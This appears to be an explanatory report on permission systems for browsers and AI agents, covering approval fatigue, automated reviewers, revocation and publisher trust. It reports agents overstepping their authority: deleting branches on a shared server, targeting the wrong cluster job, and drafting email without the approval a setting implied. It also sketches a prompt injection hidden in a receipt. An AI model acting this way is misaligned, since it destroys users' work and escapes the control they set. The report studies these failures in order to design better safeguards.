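| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the human or the reviewer could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943. That is six more than the reviewer alone, an increase from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 800 more than the human alone.

A second check is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they don't suggest that people were good at spotting the reviewer's mistakes. The commands that the reviewer missed may also have looked more innocent to people.

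The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate did not change. Anthropic estimates that developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so many would see more than 50 in one workday.

Approval fatigue would produce a drop like this, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. In either case, fatigue explains only part of the result. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five out of six dangerous commands, so a product that only asked less often might not do much better.

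### Testers with nothing to lose

The obvious objection is that the testers had no reason to care, since the files were not theirs and they were being paid to finish a task. They might also have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in the test environment.

Earlier research on browser warnings suggests that a laboratory setting can affect how people respond to them. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 study in which 57 people saw a certificate warning while logging in to a bank's website, and 53% continued. Among those who used their own passwords, instead of playing a role with invented ones, only 36% did. In a later study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe or wanted to complete the task.

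The trial therefore probably underestimates how often people catch a dangerous command in their own work, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if developers on their own projects stopped dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would stop about 41% of them, less than half the reviewer's share.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. These users had something to lose, but they had chosen their own settings. People may prefer manual approval for riskier work, such as changes to a live database, which would raise the 6.3% figure even if their judgement was good.

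The trial has two other limitations. Its published results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the testers or the reviewer would have stopped a harmless one, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since the same announcement made auto mode the default for most individual users and teams.

The trial also did not test people who see only a few requests, each chosen because it is risky. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the trial if people pay more attention when examining one important change than when answering a fiftieth prompt. The browser warnings give some reason to expect that, because people did heed messages that were rare and usually right, but it has not yet been tested for agents.

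### Why people refuse notifications and approve commands

Web users turn down most notification requests, while Claude Code's users approve nearly every action. Chrome's figures for other permissions suggest that the difference depends on whether people need the permission for what they are doing, rather than on greater caution with browsers than with agents. In Harbach's data, people allowed notifications 10% to 20% of the time but the microphone or camera 61% to 70% of the time, even though a camera can do far more harm than a notification. People grant camera access because they have usually just tried to join a video call, and the call is no use without it.

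Notification requests mostly benefit the site, by helping it bring visitors back. Users lose nothing by refusing, and they avoid a stream of messages. The requests also tend to appear at a bad moment. Harbach found that 84% of prompts for the four most common permissions appeared when the user had not clicked or typed anything on the page in the previous five seconds.

An agent asks for permission in the middle of work the user requested. If a developer tells an agent to fix a failing test and it asks to run the test, refusing makes little sense. Refusing may also stall the job, so an agent's prompt often doesn't meet the condition that people can refuse without losing the task. Approving has an immediate benefit, while any harm is unlikely and may not show until later. A hijacked agent's request would look much like the others and come at the same point in the work.

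Permission prompts are meant to get users to decide whether a request is safe, which they often can't judge. Users seem to decide instead whether they want what is being requested, which they usually can judge. For notifications, the two questions have nearly the same answer, because unwanted requests are also the most likely to be abusive. But a user may want the result of a shell command without knowing that the command will also upload a password.

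The 39% rejection rate for plans fits this account. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, and the user can see whether it matches what they had in mind. Rejecting it doesn't end the task, because the agent can draw up another. A plan also comes before the work begins. Bilogrevic and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which people made twice as many errors when interrupted during a task as when interrupted between tasks.

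However, most rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous. A user who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong database is paying attention, but might still miss a step that exposes customer records. Anthropic has not published a trial that planted dangerous steps in plans, so the 39% is evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they would catch an attack in one.

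## Consent through action: letting a user's choice carry the permission

Some browser features let an ordinary action grant permission. When a user chooses a photo to upload, for example, that choice also lets the site read the photo, so the browser doesn't ask for permission separately.

### The file picker

Suppose someone is adding a photo of a kitchen to a rental listing:

1. The user clicks the page's upload button.
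2. The browser opens a window that lists the files on the computer. The page can neither draw in this window nor read it.
3. The user picks the photo.
4. The browser gives the page that photo, and nothing else from the folder.

Since 2008, Chromium's browser kernel has blocked the upload of any file the user hasn't picked, even if an attacker controls the page.

When a user chooses a file in a file picker, that choice gives the site permission to read that file and no others. A permission prompt would have to ask whether the site may read files in general, so a user who only wanted to share a photo of their kitchen would also give it access to their tax returns. At a standards meeting recorded in W3C (2023), one participant imagined a web with a "get access to file" permission and no picker, and said they would rather add the picker than create the permission.

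The picker controls what a site receives but not what it does afterwards, so the site can still keep the photo or publish it. The larger the chosen object, the more the permission can exceed what the user meant to allow. Someone who picks a folder to edit one picture gives the page access to every file inside. Device choosers have a similar weakness. The Web Serial chooser gives a site access to a single port, but the site can then send any command the device will accept.

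### User activation

When a page opens a pop-up window or plays a video, the user has nothing to select. For many such actions, browsers require only *user activation*, which means the user has clicked, tapped or pressed a key on the page.

The stricter form is *transient activation*. As WebKit's *The User Activation API* explains, a click starts a hidden timer for that tab, which gives the page time to finish a task such as preparing an image before it opens the sharing menu. In *increase transient activation duration to 5s*, Rousso (2022) proposed a five-second timer for WebKit to match other browsers. Some features also use up the activation, according to MDN's *Transient activation*, so a page can't open a dozen pop-ups from one click. *Sticky activation* records only that the user has interacted with the page at some point. MDN's *Sticky activation* notes that moving the mouse or scrolling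 doesn't count, because people do both without meaning anything by it.

A page can't get around the rule by faking a click. The HTML standard, as quoted in Nguyen (2023), in *[user-activation] Fix html/user-activation/activation-trigger-pointerevent.html WPT*, accepts only events whose "isTrusted" attribute is true. The browser sets that attribute, and it marks clicks generated by the page's own script as untrusted.

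Activation is still poor evidence of what the user wanted, because a click on "next photo" can unlock a pop-up as easily as a click on "open map". Eric (2020) calls activation a weak protection that sometimes grants a power nobody wanted and sometimes blocks a wanted action, for instance because the page took too long to respond. In W3C's *Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024), the notes of a session on permissions, browser makers similarly say that the "user gesture requirement isn't much of a filter."

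### User-driven access control

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed extending the picker's principle to cameras, location, contacts and the clipboard. An app would leave a space on its screen, and a trusted part of the operating system would draw the button there. When the user pressed a camera button, the system would immediately take a photo and pass only that photo to the app. The app would never have direct access to the camera, so it couldn't take another photo later. For a video, access would end when the user pressed stop.

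To see how many apps could work this way, the researchers examined 100 popular Android apps from November 2011. They found 143 uses of protected resources, and 62% of these needed access only in direct response to something the user did. After allowing for other remedies, such as a button that schedules a regular backup, they judged that only five of the apps needed permanent access, although Android was giving it to all 100.

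The design also matched what people already assumed. In a survey of 186 people, most thought an app could not, and should not be able to, use the camera or send a text before they pressed the relevant button. They were less strict about location. Five in six respondents were men and nearly all had used a smartphone, so other users' assumptions might differ.

Roesner and colleagues also reviewed 70 past bugs in Chrome and Firefox that had exposed users' resources, and concluded that their design would have prevented 61. They were assessing their own system, but the figure is plausible because many of the bugs let a page obtain data or start a download without any real action by the user, which the design rules out.

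### A ranking of ways to ask

No platform can turn every power into a button. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, ranked four methods by how much of the user's attention they consume, and advised designers to take the first that fits:

1. **Grant it automatically** if the user can easily undo the action, or if abuse would merely annoy. Changing the wallpaper is an example. The system should show which app did it.
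2. **Use a trusted interface** if the user starts the action or can alter it. This covers pickers, buttons that the platform draws, and *review screens*, such as an editable preview of a text message that goes out only when the user presses "send".
3. **Show a dialogue** if neither applies and the user is there to answer.
4. **Warn at installation** only if the app must act later without the user, for example to erase messages from a stolen phone.

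They sorted 83 smartphone permissions this way. The first method suited 55%, the second 23%, the third 16% and the last 6%. They also applied the scheme to 20 popular iPhone apps and found that a user would have seen an average of one dialogue for every four apps. They didn't test whether people made better decisions under the scheme.

Felt and colleagues also warned against offering two ways to get the same capability. Android developers could pass a text message to the system's own messaging screen or request permission to send it directly, and they often requested the permission. An agent maker can make the same mistake by adding a file picker to an agent whose shell can already open any file.

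### Chrome's permission elements

Google adopted the idea of a browser-drawn button in an experimental "permission" element, which it tested on live websites from Chrome 126 to Chrome 143. According to Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026), Apple and Mozilla objected that a single element covering every power was too complicated, so Google split it up. A location button arrived in Chrome 144 in January 2026. *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element* (Viana and Le, 2026) announced a button for the camera and microphone in Chrome 151, and Chrome Status' *Capability elements* describes a separate button for each.

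A site decides where the button goes and, within limits, how it looks. Chromium's *Technical README* for the original element explains that clicking it opens a browser prompt, and that this second step stops a site from getting permission with a single misleading click. The click is therefore deliberately different from a choice in the picker, because it only asks for the prompt, and the user grants permission by accepting it. If the user has already granted location access, clicking the newer button fetches the location without another prompt.

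Google and its partners published these results:

| Site | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom | Before and after, for everyone joining from desktop Chrome | 46.9% fewer failures to start the camera or microphone |
| Immobiliare.it | Old and new location process | 20% rise in the success rate |
| ZapImóveis | A/B test | 54.4% of users who had blocked location later allowed it |
| Cisco | Old prompts and new element | Recovery after a refusal rose from about 10% to over 65% |
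| Google Meet | Not described | 131% more recoveries after a refusal |

The improvement is large for people who had blocked a site and then changed their minds, because they can now click a button where they need it instead of having to find the right page in the browser's settings. But Zoom's comparison had no control group, and Chrome for Developers' *Rethink web permissions* (2025) gives no matching recovery rate for the ZapImóveis users who did not get the element.

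All five results also count a grant as a success, so they provide little evidence of whether the element helps people turn down a site they shouldn't trust. The 2024 session notes report that more people in the early trial chose to allow access only once, which is one modest sign of care.

### Tricking people into clicking

If a click grants a power, a dishonest page has a reason to trick the user into clicking. In *clickjacking*, a page hides a real button under a picture of something else, or slides it under the pointer just as the user is about to click. A real button that the user doesn't see or recognise is more dangerous than a fake one, because clicking a fake one grants nothing.

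Both designs answer with rules about display:

| Trick | 2012 proposal | Chrome's element |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the button | It works only when fully visible | It must be at least 90% visible |
| Making it see-through or unreadable | It must be opaque | It must be opaque, with enough contrast between text and background |
| Moving it under the pointer | It must stay still and visible for 200 milliseconds | It must be visible for 100 milliseconds, and a move disables it briefly |
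| Filling the page with buttons | No limit given | Three active buttons for each type of permission |

The 2012 design also stopped adverts embedded in a page from showing these buttons unless the page allowed it, because users might think the buttons belonged to the main site.

Display rules can't make people understand what they see. Roesner and colleagues described a tic-tac-toe game that uses real location buttons as its circles. The player sees the button clearly and means to click it, but doesn't know that the move shares their location. Chrome's limit of three buttons would interfere with this particular game, and its second prompt would mention location, but that prompt is another question that people may click through without reading.

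### When an agent does the clicking

These safeguards depend on the assumption that only a person can produce a genuine click. Roesner and colleagues made this an explicit rule. Their system accepted input from physical devices such as a mouse or touchscreen, and it did not let one application create input for another. An agent that operates a browser creates input for another application. Chrome's documentation, as quoted by PPC Land, describes the agent's clicks and typing "as though it were the human user engaging with your website".

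Before agents, a click on "confirm order" was fair evidence that someone had looked at the page and wanted the goods. Now it may mean only that a model chose the button's coordinates. The website has little else to judge by. Huang (2025) points out in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* that agents can inherit the user's identity from the browser, so the account looks right to the site.

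The "isTrusted" test can't show that a person clicked. It distinguishes events created by the page's own scripts from input that arrives through the browser, and an agent can send input through the browser too, for instance by using its debugging interface. Viana and Le describe the camera element as responding to a "physical tap", which an agent's click is not. Protection then depends on the browser's prompt. An agent confined to the web page can't answer that prompt, but an agent that controls the whole desktop can click "Allow".

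WebMCP avoids simulated clicks, but the site still needs a way to reach the person. An early W3C draft included a request for user interaction that a purchase tool could make partway through its work. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the minutes of a meeting in June, records a proposal to replace it with three modes:

- **Interactive:** the page itself collects the answer.
- **Form:** the agent's program shows a form and passes the answers back to the tool.
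- **URL:** the user opens a separate address, away from the agent, which suits passwords and other sensitive details.

The group agreed to specify the interactive mode first and keep discussing the others. In September, Google's guidance for developers still described the older request.

All three modes depend on reaching a human. At the same meeting, Dominic Farolino, who works on WebMCP for Chrome, said that the browser "does not always know an agent is driving". The agent may be part of the browser, an extension, a script in the page or a program on a distant server. The minutes record no decision on whether an agent's clicks should count as user activation. WebMCP Marketing, a promotional site and therefore a weak source, mentions a flag called "agentInvoked" that would let a website detect when an agent had submitted a form. Such a flag could help with honest agents that use WebMCP,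 but an agent that imitates a mouse would not need to set it.

Browser makers also disagree about WebMCP itself. W3C TAG's *Incubation* recorded WebKit's position as negative and Mozilla as watching with interest. Farolino wrote in August 2026 that Mozilla had come to support the part of WebMCP that lets pages register functions in JavaScript.

One remedy would be to go back to the 2012 rule and let only physical input unlock sensitive powers. That would work for an agent on the user's own laptop, where the user can click. It would be awkward for a browser on a remote server, because the server has no mouse attached and the user may be following in a chat app.

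### "Clean up my branches"

Users usually tell an agent what they want in a sentence, so its makers are tempted to treat that sentence as the permission. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, five have no permission settings for users to fill in. These systems predict the rules from context, which typically includes the user's request.

Commercial products do something similar. Michael and Roesner saw Claude's chatbot create an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the prompt. The draft was harmless, and Felt and colleagues' first rule would allow it automatically because the user can delete it. The fault was in the setting, which appeared to mean that Claude would ask first but gave the user no way to require it.

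Anthropic's log of its own agents' mistakes includes a harder case. Programmers use *branches* to keep separate lines of work in one project. Some branches are only on the programmer's computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those whose names fitted a pattern.

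What does a request such as "clean up my branches" actually permit? A reasonable reading might be:

| Status | Actions |
|---|---|
| Plainly granted | List the user's branches, check which ones contain finished work, and suggest what to remove |
| Arguably granted | Delete branches on the user's own computer whose work is already in the main version |
| Not granted | Delete branches on the shared server, discard unfinished work, remove a colleague's branch, or use a password found along the way |

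The middle row is difficult because "clean up" normally means removing something. A user who came back to find only a list of suggestions might be annoyed. Under Anthropic's stricter rule for its automated reviewer, the phrase doesn't authorise a batch deletion at all. Anything the agent selects itself stays unauthorised until the user agrees. The rule adds an extra question in easy cases, but a wrong guess can destroy work that exists nowhere else. Even with such a rule, reviewers can misjudge how far a user's consent extends.

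The sentence specifies an action but leaves the agent to choose the objects. This also happened when another user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it. A file picker avoids this problem because the user has to select the file.

### Objects, plans and scopes

The agent could fill the gap in three ways before it deletes anything.

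| Method | What the user does | What the agent can then delete | Are choice and grant identical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing objects | Ticks nine branches in a list | Those nine | Yes, if a program outside the model enforces it |
| Approving a plan | Accepts "delete finished branches older than 90 days" | Whatever the model takes the plan to cover | No |
| Granting a scope for one task | Allows deletion of local branches in this project until the task ends | Any local branch in the project | No |

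Only the first keeps the picker's property, and only under conditions that the browser's picker already meets. The version-control software has to supply the list, because a model could omit that a branch contains a colleague's unfinished work. The deletion tool has to accept only the nine branches the user ticked, and it should check that nobody has added work to them since.

A plan is easier to read than a list of 60 branches, and users engage with plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. But approving a plan doesn't settle what "finished" means, or whether the 90 days are counted from a branch's creation or its last change. If the plan named every branch and a program restricted the agent to those branches, approving it would amount to choosing objects.

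A scope permits more than the user has in mind, since it covers branches they would want to keep, but a program can enforce it without interpreting anyone's words. The server is outside the scope, so the mistake in Anthropic's log could not have happened. For a coding agent, a scope is often the only practical choice of the three, because nobody can pick every file in advance. The user can still choose the objects for the few steps that are hard to reverse.

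Picking also seems ill suited to tasks where the user wants the agent to find the object, as with "find the invoice in my mail and pay it". Roesner and colleagues partly addressed this in 2012 by including a search box in their picker. The user typed a query, each connected app showed its own results inside the picker, and the program that had asked for a file received only the item the user selected. A mail service could do the same for an agent by showing the user three likely invoices and passing on only the one they click, so the model never reads the rest of the mailbox. The bank could then show the payee and amount on its own review screen, where pressing "pay" sends only that payment.

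## Lasting permissions: expiry, visibility and withdrawal

When someone presses "pay" on a bank's review screen, the permission covers one payment and ends with it. Many other permissions last longer. A user who lets a news site send notifications may still get them two years later, after forgetting about the site.

| Grant | When it ends | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One-time | After a single action | "Allow this action" in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension |
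| Session | When the visit or task ends | "Allow this time" for the camera in Chrome |
| Standing | When the user or the platform removes it | Permission to send notifications |

Product labels don't always match these distinctions. Google's *One-time permissions in Chrome* uses "one-time" for a grant that lasts a whole visit, during which a site can turn the camera on repeatedly.

With a one-time grant, the user only has to judge the action in front of them. With a standing grant, they also have to predict how the holder will behave later. A site may be honest when the user clicks "Allow" and then run short of money, change owners or be hacked. Browser extensions carry the same risk, since their permissions can remain in place after a change of owner. An agent's behaviour also depends on what it reads, so the safety of a standing grant to read a mailbox depends partly on the emails that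 arrive later.

### Spam and scams by notification

Web notifications can reach people who don't have the site open, which is useful for calendars and chat. After the user clicks "Allow" once, the site can send messages until someone withdraws the permission.

Chromium Blog's *Protecting Chrome users from abusive notifications* (2020) describes two kinds of abuse. Some sites tricked or forced people into agreeing to notifications, for example by withholding an article until the visitor clicked "Allow". Others sent fake chat messages, fake system warnings, phishing attempts or links to malware. Abusive prompts were among the most common complaints about Chrome, and a small number of sites accounted for a large share of the requests and the notifications.

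Google first targeted requests for permission to send notifications. Chromium Blog's *Introducing quieter permission UI for notifications* (2020) announced a quieter prompt in January. From July, Chrome 84 automatically used this prompt for sites that made deceptive requests and warned users that the site might be trying to trick them. Site owners had at least 30 days to fix the problem and ask for another review. The penalty applied only to new requests, so it didn't help people who had already clicked "Allow".

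Later in 2020, Google extended the penalty in Chrome 86 to sites that sent abusive messages. An ordinary-looking prompt can lead to scam messages, so Google's web crawler sometimes subscribed to a site's notifications and checked what arrived. Google also acknowledged that many people had already allowed abusive sites by mistake. It planned to reset those sites' permission from "granted" to "default", which would stop the messages unless the user returned to the site and turned them on again.

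### Removing grants from sites people ignore

The penalties in Chrome 84 and Chrome 86 depended on evidence of abuse. In October 2025 Google went further and began removing notification permission from sites the user ignored, even if they had broken no rule. Chrome already did this for camera and location permissions. Android Authority's *Chrome's got a new trick to spare you from useless notifications* (2025) dates the announcement to 10 October.

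Chrome removes some sites' notification permission, mainly because users interact with fewer than 1% of all notifications, according to Agarwal's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*. It does this only if the user interacts very little with the site and the site sends a lot of notifications. Web apps the user has installed are exempt. Chrome tells the user about each removal, and the user can restore the permission or turn the feature off.

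Agarwal reports that tests showed a significant reduction in notifications with only a minimal change in total clicks, but gives no numbers for either. Sites that sent fewer notifications got more clicks. Clicks are an imperfect measure of value, because someone can read that a train is late without tapping the notification. The volume rule gives such notifications some protection, since a site that sends two useful alerts a month should keep its permission.

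By August 2026 Google had combined several measures against abusive notifications. *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications* (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026) credits them with cutting notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day during the year. Chrome now also removes permission from sites whose messages have repeatedly triggered warnings, and from networks of sites that coordinate abuse. Google's servers limit disruptive sites to 1,000 messages a minute, with tighter limits for repeat offenders. The 7 billion figure is for all the measures combined, so it doesn't show which worked best. It also counts notifications, and Google gives no estimate of how many people avoided a scam.

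Two of the changes made it easier for users to change their minds. On Android, people can unsubscribe from a site with one tap on the notification itself, so they don't have to find a settings page. *Lighter notification prompts on Android* (Agarwal and Sartori, 2026) describes a prompt, introduced with Chrome 155, that leaves the page usable and disappears if the user ignores it. The user can still subscribe later from the site's controls. Google found that people understood this prompt about as well as the old one and that it disrupted them much less.

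### Permissions that run out

Google added an "Allow this time" option for location, camera and microphone to desktop Chrome in 2023. Google's research had found that people often weren't ready to make a lasting decision because they didn't yet know whether they would get anything in return. Firefox already granted all three permissions temporarily unless the user ticked a box, and Safari did the same for location.

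In Chrome the grant ends as soon as one of these things happens:

- The user closes the page or moves to another one.
- Sixteen hours have passed.
- The user withdraws it, or an employer's policy overrides it.
- The page has been in the background for five minutes.

The last rule has an exception: the five-minute timer doesn't start until the page stops using the camera or microphone. A page can't read the user's location from the background, but a video call has to continue while the user looks at another tab. If someone joins a call at 9 a.m. and forgets to leave, the page could keep access to the camera until 1 a.m.

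While the option is in force, Chrome reports the permission to the site as "granted", so the site can't tell whether the user chose the temporary or the lasting version. This makes it harder to pester people who chose the temporary one.

The wording of the lasting option has become less clear. In 2023 it was "Allow on every visit". Google's *Change site settings permissions* now lists it as "Allow while visiting the site", which a hurried reader could take to mean only the current visit.

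### The red dot

When a page uses the camera in the background, Chrome shows a red dot on the page's tab. The dot helps the user notice unexpected use, such as a camera that is still on after a call.

Google gives no figures on how many people notice the dot on the tab. The closest evidence is about prompts, which are larger and are meant to be answered. Harbach's questionnaires showed that many people who ignore a prompt haven't seen it. The dot is probably easier to miss when it's on a tab behind the one someone is reading. It also can't show whether a use is legitimate, because it looks the same during a call with a colleague as during a call with a scammer.

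An indicator light suits a camera because recording takes time. An agent can read a file in a fraction of a second, so a light that came on only during use would go out almost immediately. Users need a record they can check afterwards.

### Twenty-one research systems and five products

Michael and Roesner studied how agents let individual users set permissions, rather than rules that developers set for everyone. Between April and early June 2026, they started with well-known and recent papers, followed the citations and collected 30 candidates. They dropped nine that dealt with language models alone, offered no settings for individual users or described no concrete system. Of the remaining 21, eight had passed peer review, 12 were preprints and one was open-source software without a paper.

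They classified each system by how users state what they want, how the system turns that into internal rules, and how it enforces those rules. Some systems appear more than once in a row.

| Stage | Approaches, with the number of systems |
|---|---|
| Stating a policy | Plain language (6), fixed options (5), no way to state one (5), security labels (3), structured rules (2), anything including program code (1) |
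| Turning it into rules | Used exactly as given (9), predicted by AI from the request or context (7), translated by AI (4), translated by a fixed program (2), no translation (1) |
| Enforcing the rules | A program without AI (12), a model that judges compliance (3), checking code written by AI (4), the user's answer each time (3), the outside tool's own checks (1), the agent's own compliance (1) |

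Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in each system: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and predictable enforcement. Every system was designed to provide at least one, but none fully achieved all three.

Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Two other systems learned rules from the user's earlier answers but gave the user no way to reverse those rules. If someone once allowed such a system to share an address with a courier, it might treat that answer as permission for similar requests later.

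To test the products, the researchers set up test accounts, granted a few permissions, tried tasks under each setting, then withdrew the permissions and tried again. The products were the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode. They were generally better than the research systems at letting users change settings later, but they more often made users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely control. In Codex, for instance, users could switch the reviewer on or off for a session but not for a single tool.

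Claude Cowork had the clearest problem with withdrawal. Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions stayed in the history and still had it if the user reopened them. The only remedies they found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

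They also reproduced Claude's unapproved email draft at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. At the time, the only way to rule out such actions was to block the tool completely.

The study covers products from only two companies. One researcher did most of the classification. This affects the counts in the table but not the Cowork finding, which anyone with the same version could have checked.

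### Changes since the tests

Anthropic has since added an "Always ask" setting that deals with part of the approval problem. It is meant to require the user's answer in every mode. *Get started with Claude Cowork* explains that a tool marked "Needs approval" requires the user's approval in Manual mode. In Auto mode, which is becoming the default on most plans, the tool runs without approval unless an automated check flags the action as risky.

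"Always ask" was still rolling out in late November. The user can override it by later choosing "Always allow" for the same tool, even on a phone, and Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking. "Needs approval" still suggests something that Auto mode doesn't do.

On 23 June, after the tests, Anthropic added a way to delete Cowork sessions (Anthropic, 2026). Deleting an old session should stop anyone from reopening it with its folder access, but it also deletes the conversation. Cowork now runs most new tasks on Anthropic's servers and reaches the user's files through the desktop app. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the software checks each local file or tool against the user's permissions before a session uses it. Neither of these two help pages explains how to disconnect a folder.

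A Cowork project works more like a standing grant, because every new session in the project gets the project's folders. Users can change those folders after creating the project, but Anthropic's guide doesn't explain whether a running session loses access to a folder that the user removes from the project.

Anthropic's browser extension offers more control. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a page that lists the sites with standing approval, lets the user withdraw approval for each site and shows a history of permissions. Even on an approved site, Claude asks again before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization. The guide mentions no expiry date for a site's approval, so the user has to remember to review the list.

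### A life cycle for an agent's grant

The browser record and the Cowork case suggest five requirements for a grant to an agent:

1. **Scope.** The grant names the objects, the actions and the task, such as "read the files in Receipts for October's expense report".
2. **Expiry.** It ends when the task ends or at a set deadline, whichever comes first. Chrome's background timer would be a poor model, because people use agents in order to do something else.
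3. **A record of use.** The program that enforces the grant notes each file or message the agent opens and each change it makes. The model shouldn't write this record, because an attacker who misleads the model could then falsify it.
4. **A place to see it.** One page lists every active grant, including those held by old sessions, with the date of last use and a button to withdraw it.
5. **Withdrawal during a task.** The program checks the grant before every action, so the agent's next attempt fails. Any helper agents it has started lose access at the same time.

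Withdrawing an agent's access to a folder during a session takes more than removing the folder from a list. If the program connects the folder at the start of the session and never checks the permission again, the agent keeps its access until the next session. The program also has to deal with work in progress. If the agent is moving 40 files when the user withdraws access, it should finish or reverse the current move and leave the other files where they are.

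Withdrawing a permission also doesn't remove what the agent has already read. The text of a message stays in the prompt after the agent loses access to the mailbox, and the agent could still copy it into a document or send it through another tool. The user therefore needs two controls, one that stops further access and one that ends the task and discards what the agent has read.

### An agent at work overnight

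At 10 p.m. a user asks an agent to match the receipts in a folder with invoices in the user's email and have an expense report ready by 8 a.m. The agent may read the Receipts folder, read October messages from six suppliers, and create files in a Reports folder. All three permissions end when the report is finished, or at 8 a.m. if it isn't. The agent has no permission to send anything.

| Time | What happens | Result |
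|---|---|---|
| 11:30 p.m. | Hidden text on a receipt tells the agent to open last year's tax return | The file is outside the scope, so the program refuses and records the attempt |
| 2:15 a.m. | The agent finds that some invoices came from a seventh supplier | It lists them as missing and carries on with the others |
| 6:40 a.m. | The user sees the refused attempt on a phone and withdraws the mailbox | The next request for a message fails, but the agent keeps those it has already read |
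| 7:20 a.m. | The agent finishes the report from what it has | All remaining grants end |

The grants work fairly well, though they leave the report incomplete. The 2:15 problem shows why an unattended agent needs a way to continue without an answer. If it waits, the user wakes up to no report, and if it can widen its own scope, the limit has little value. A list of missing items lets the user see the reason and add the seventh supplier in the morning.

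Expiry, visibility and withdrawal offer less protection in the hours before 6:40, when nobody was watching the record. An injection that stayed within the scope, such as one that changed an amount in the report, would have triggered no refusal. The program could stop the task after a suspicious attempt, but false alarms would then ruin some nights' work.

Cowork already lets people leave a task running in this way. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that if the user closes the desktop app, the session continues but can't reach the computer. Someone who shut their laptop to stop the agent would therefore cut off its access to a local Receipts folder, but not to the email account.

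A task that repeats every night creates another standing grant. Cowork has an option to "Allow for all scheduled runs", which makes sense because the user may be asleep when the task needs permission. But if the task reads a mailbox, each run may include new messages that the user hadn't seen when approving the first one. Anthropic advises people to keep sensitive files and consequential actions out of scheduled tasks, check the results after each run, and pause tasks they no longer need. A grant limited to 30 runs would pause the task automatically, and the program could show the renewal prompt in the evening, when the user is there to answer.

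### Expiry and the return of prompts

Expiry brings back the repeated questions that a standing grant is meant to avoid, and users find those questions irritating. In June, Anthropic listed a bug in which some Cowork sessions asked again about folders the user had already trusted. More prompts could also make people less careful, since Claude Code's users readily approve them and many have written standing rules to avoid them.

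The objection is right about short timers on permissions that people use every day. Suppose an agent has 20 standing grants and uses five of them every working day and the rest hardly ever. If all 20 expire overnight, the user gets 25 prompts a week, all for things they have already allowed. If grants instead expire after 90 days without use, the 15 idle ones disappear and the user gets a prompt only when the agent needs one of them again.

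Chrome's 2025 policy takes the second approach, and the small change in clicks suggests that people wanted few of the notifications they lost. The rate at which they restored permissions would be better evidence, because a quick restoration usually means the removal was a mistake, but Google's announcements don't include it.

Removing idle grants still leaves the five that the agent uses every day, and a hijacked agent could do plenty of harm with those. Narrowing their scope helps more than giving them an expiry date. If a grant needs regular renewal, the agent can request it in the plan it presents before starting work, along with any new ones. Claude Code's users reject plans often enough to show that they read at least some of them, and one list at the start interrupts less than five prompts during the job.

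## Publisher trust: plug-ins, extensions and agent tools written by others

Someone who installs a browser extension gives it lasting permissions, often on every website they visit. Few people can read the code, so they go by the publisher's name and the reviews. *Publisher trust* means letting code run with wide powers because of who wrote it, whereas a sandbox limits code regardless of its author.

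Browser makers argued in the 1990s about whether to rely on trust in a program's publisher, as Microsoft's ActiveX did, or to run the program in a sandbox, as Sun's Java did. The argument matters again because people now download tools and instructions from strangers and connect them to agents that can read their mail and files.

### ActiveX and signed code

Microsoft introduced ActiveX in 1996. It let a web page include a *control*, a piece of Windows software that Internet Explorer downloaded and ran inside its own process, as Microsoft's *A break from the past, part 2* (2015) describes. The main safeguard was a digital signature:

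1. The publisher obtained a certificate and used it to sign the control.
2. The browser checked who had signed the control and that nobody had altered it since.
3. The browser asked the user whether to run it, unless the user had already marked the publisher as trusted.
4. The control ran with all the user's powers.

*Trust Management and Internet Client Security*, a set of Microsoft slides by Dillaway, compared the signature to the shrink wrap on boxed software. People who bought software in a shop relied on the maker's name, but they bought only a few boxes a year. They opened web pages all day and, as Hopwood (1997) pointed out in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, expected to read a stranger's page safely.

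In August 2000, twenty invited experts, including one from Microsoft, met in Pittsburgh to discuss the risks of ActiveX. CERT Coordination Center's *Results of the Security in ActiveX Workshop* (2000) records their view that a signature shows where a control came from but doesn't guarantee good intentions or competence. They wrote that people would ideally decide whether to install software based on what it could do. ActiveX gave users no good way to find that out, so users had to judge the source instead.

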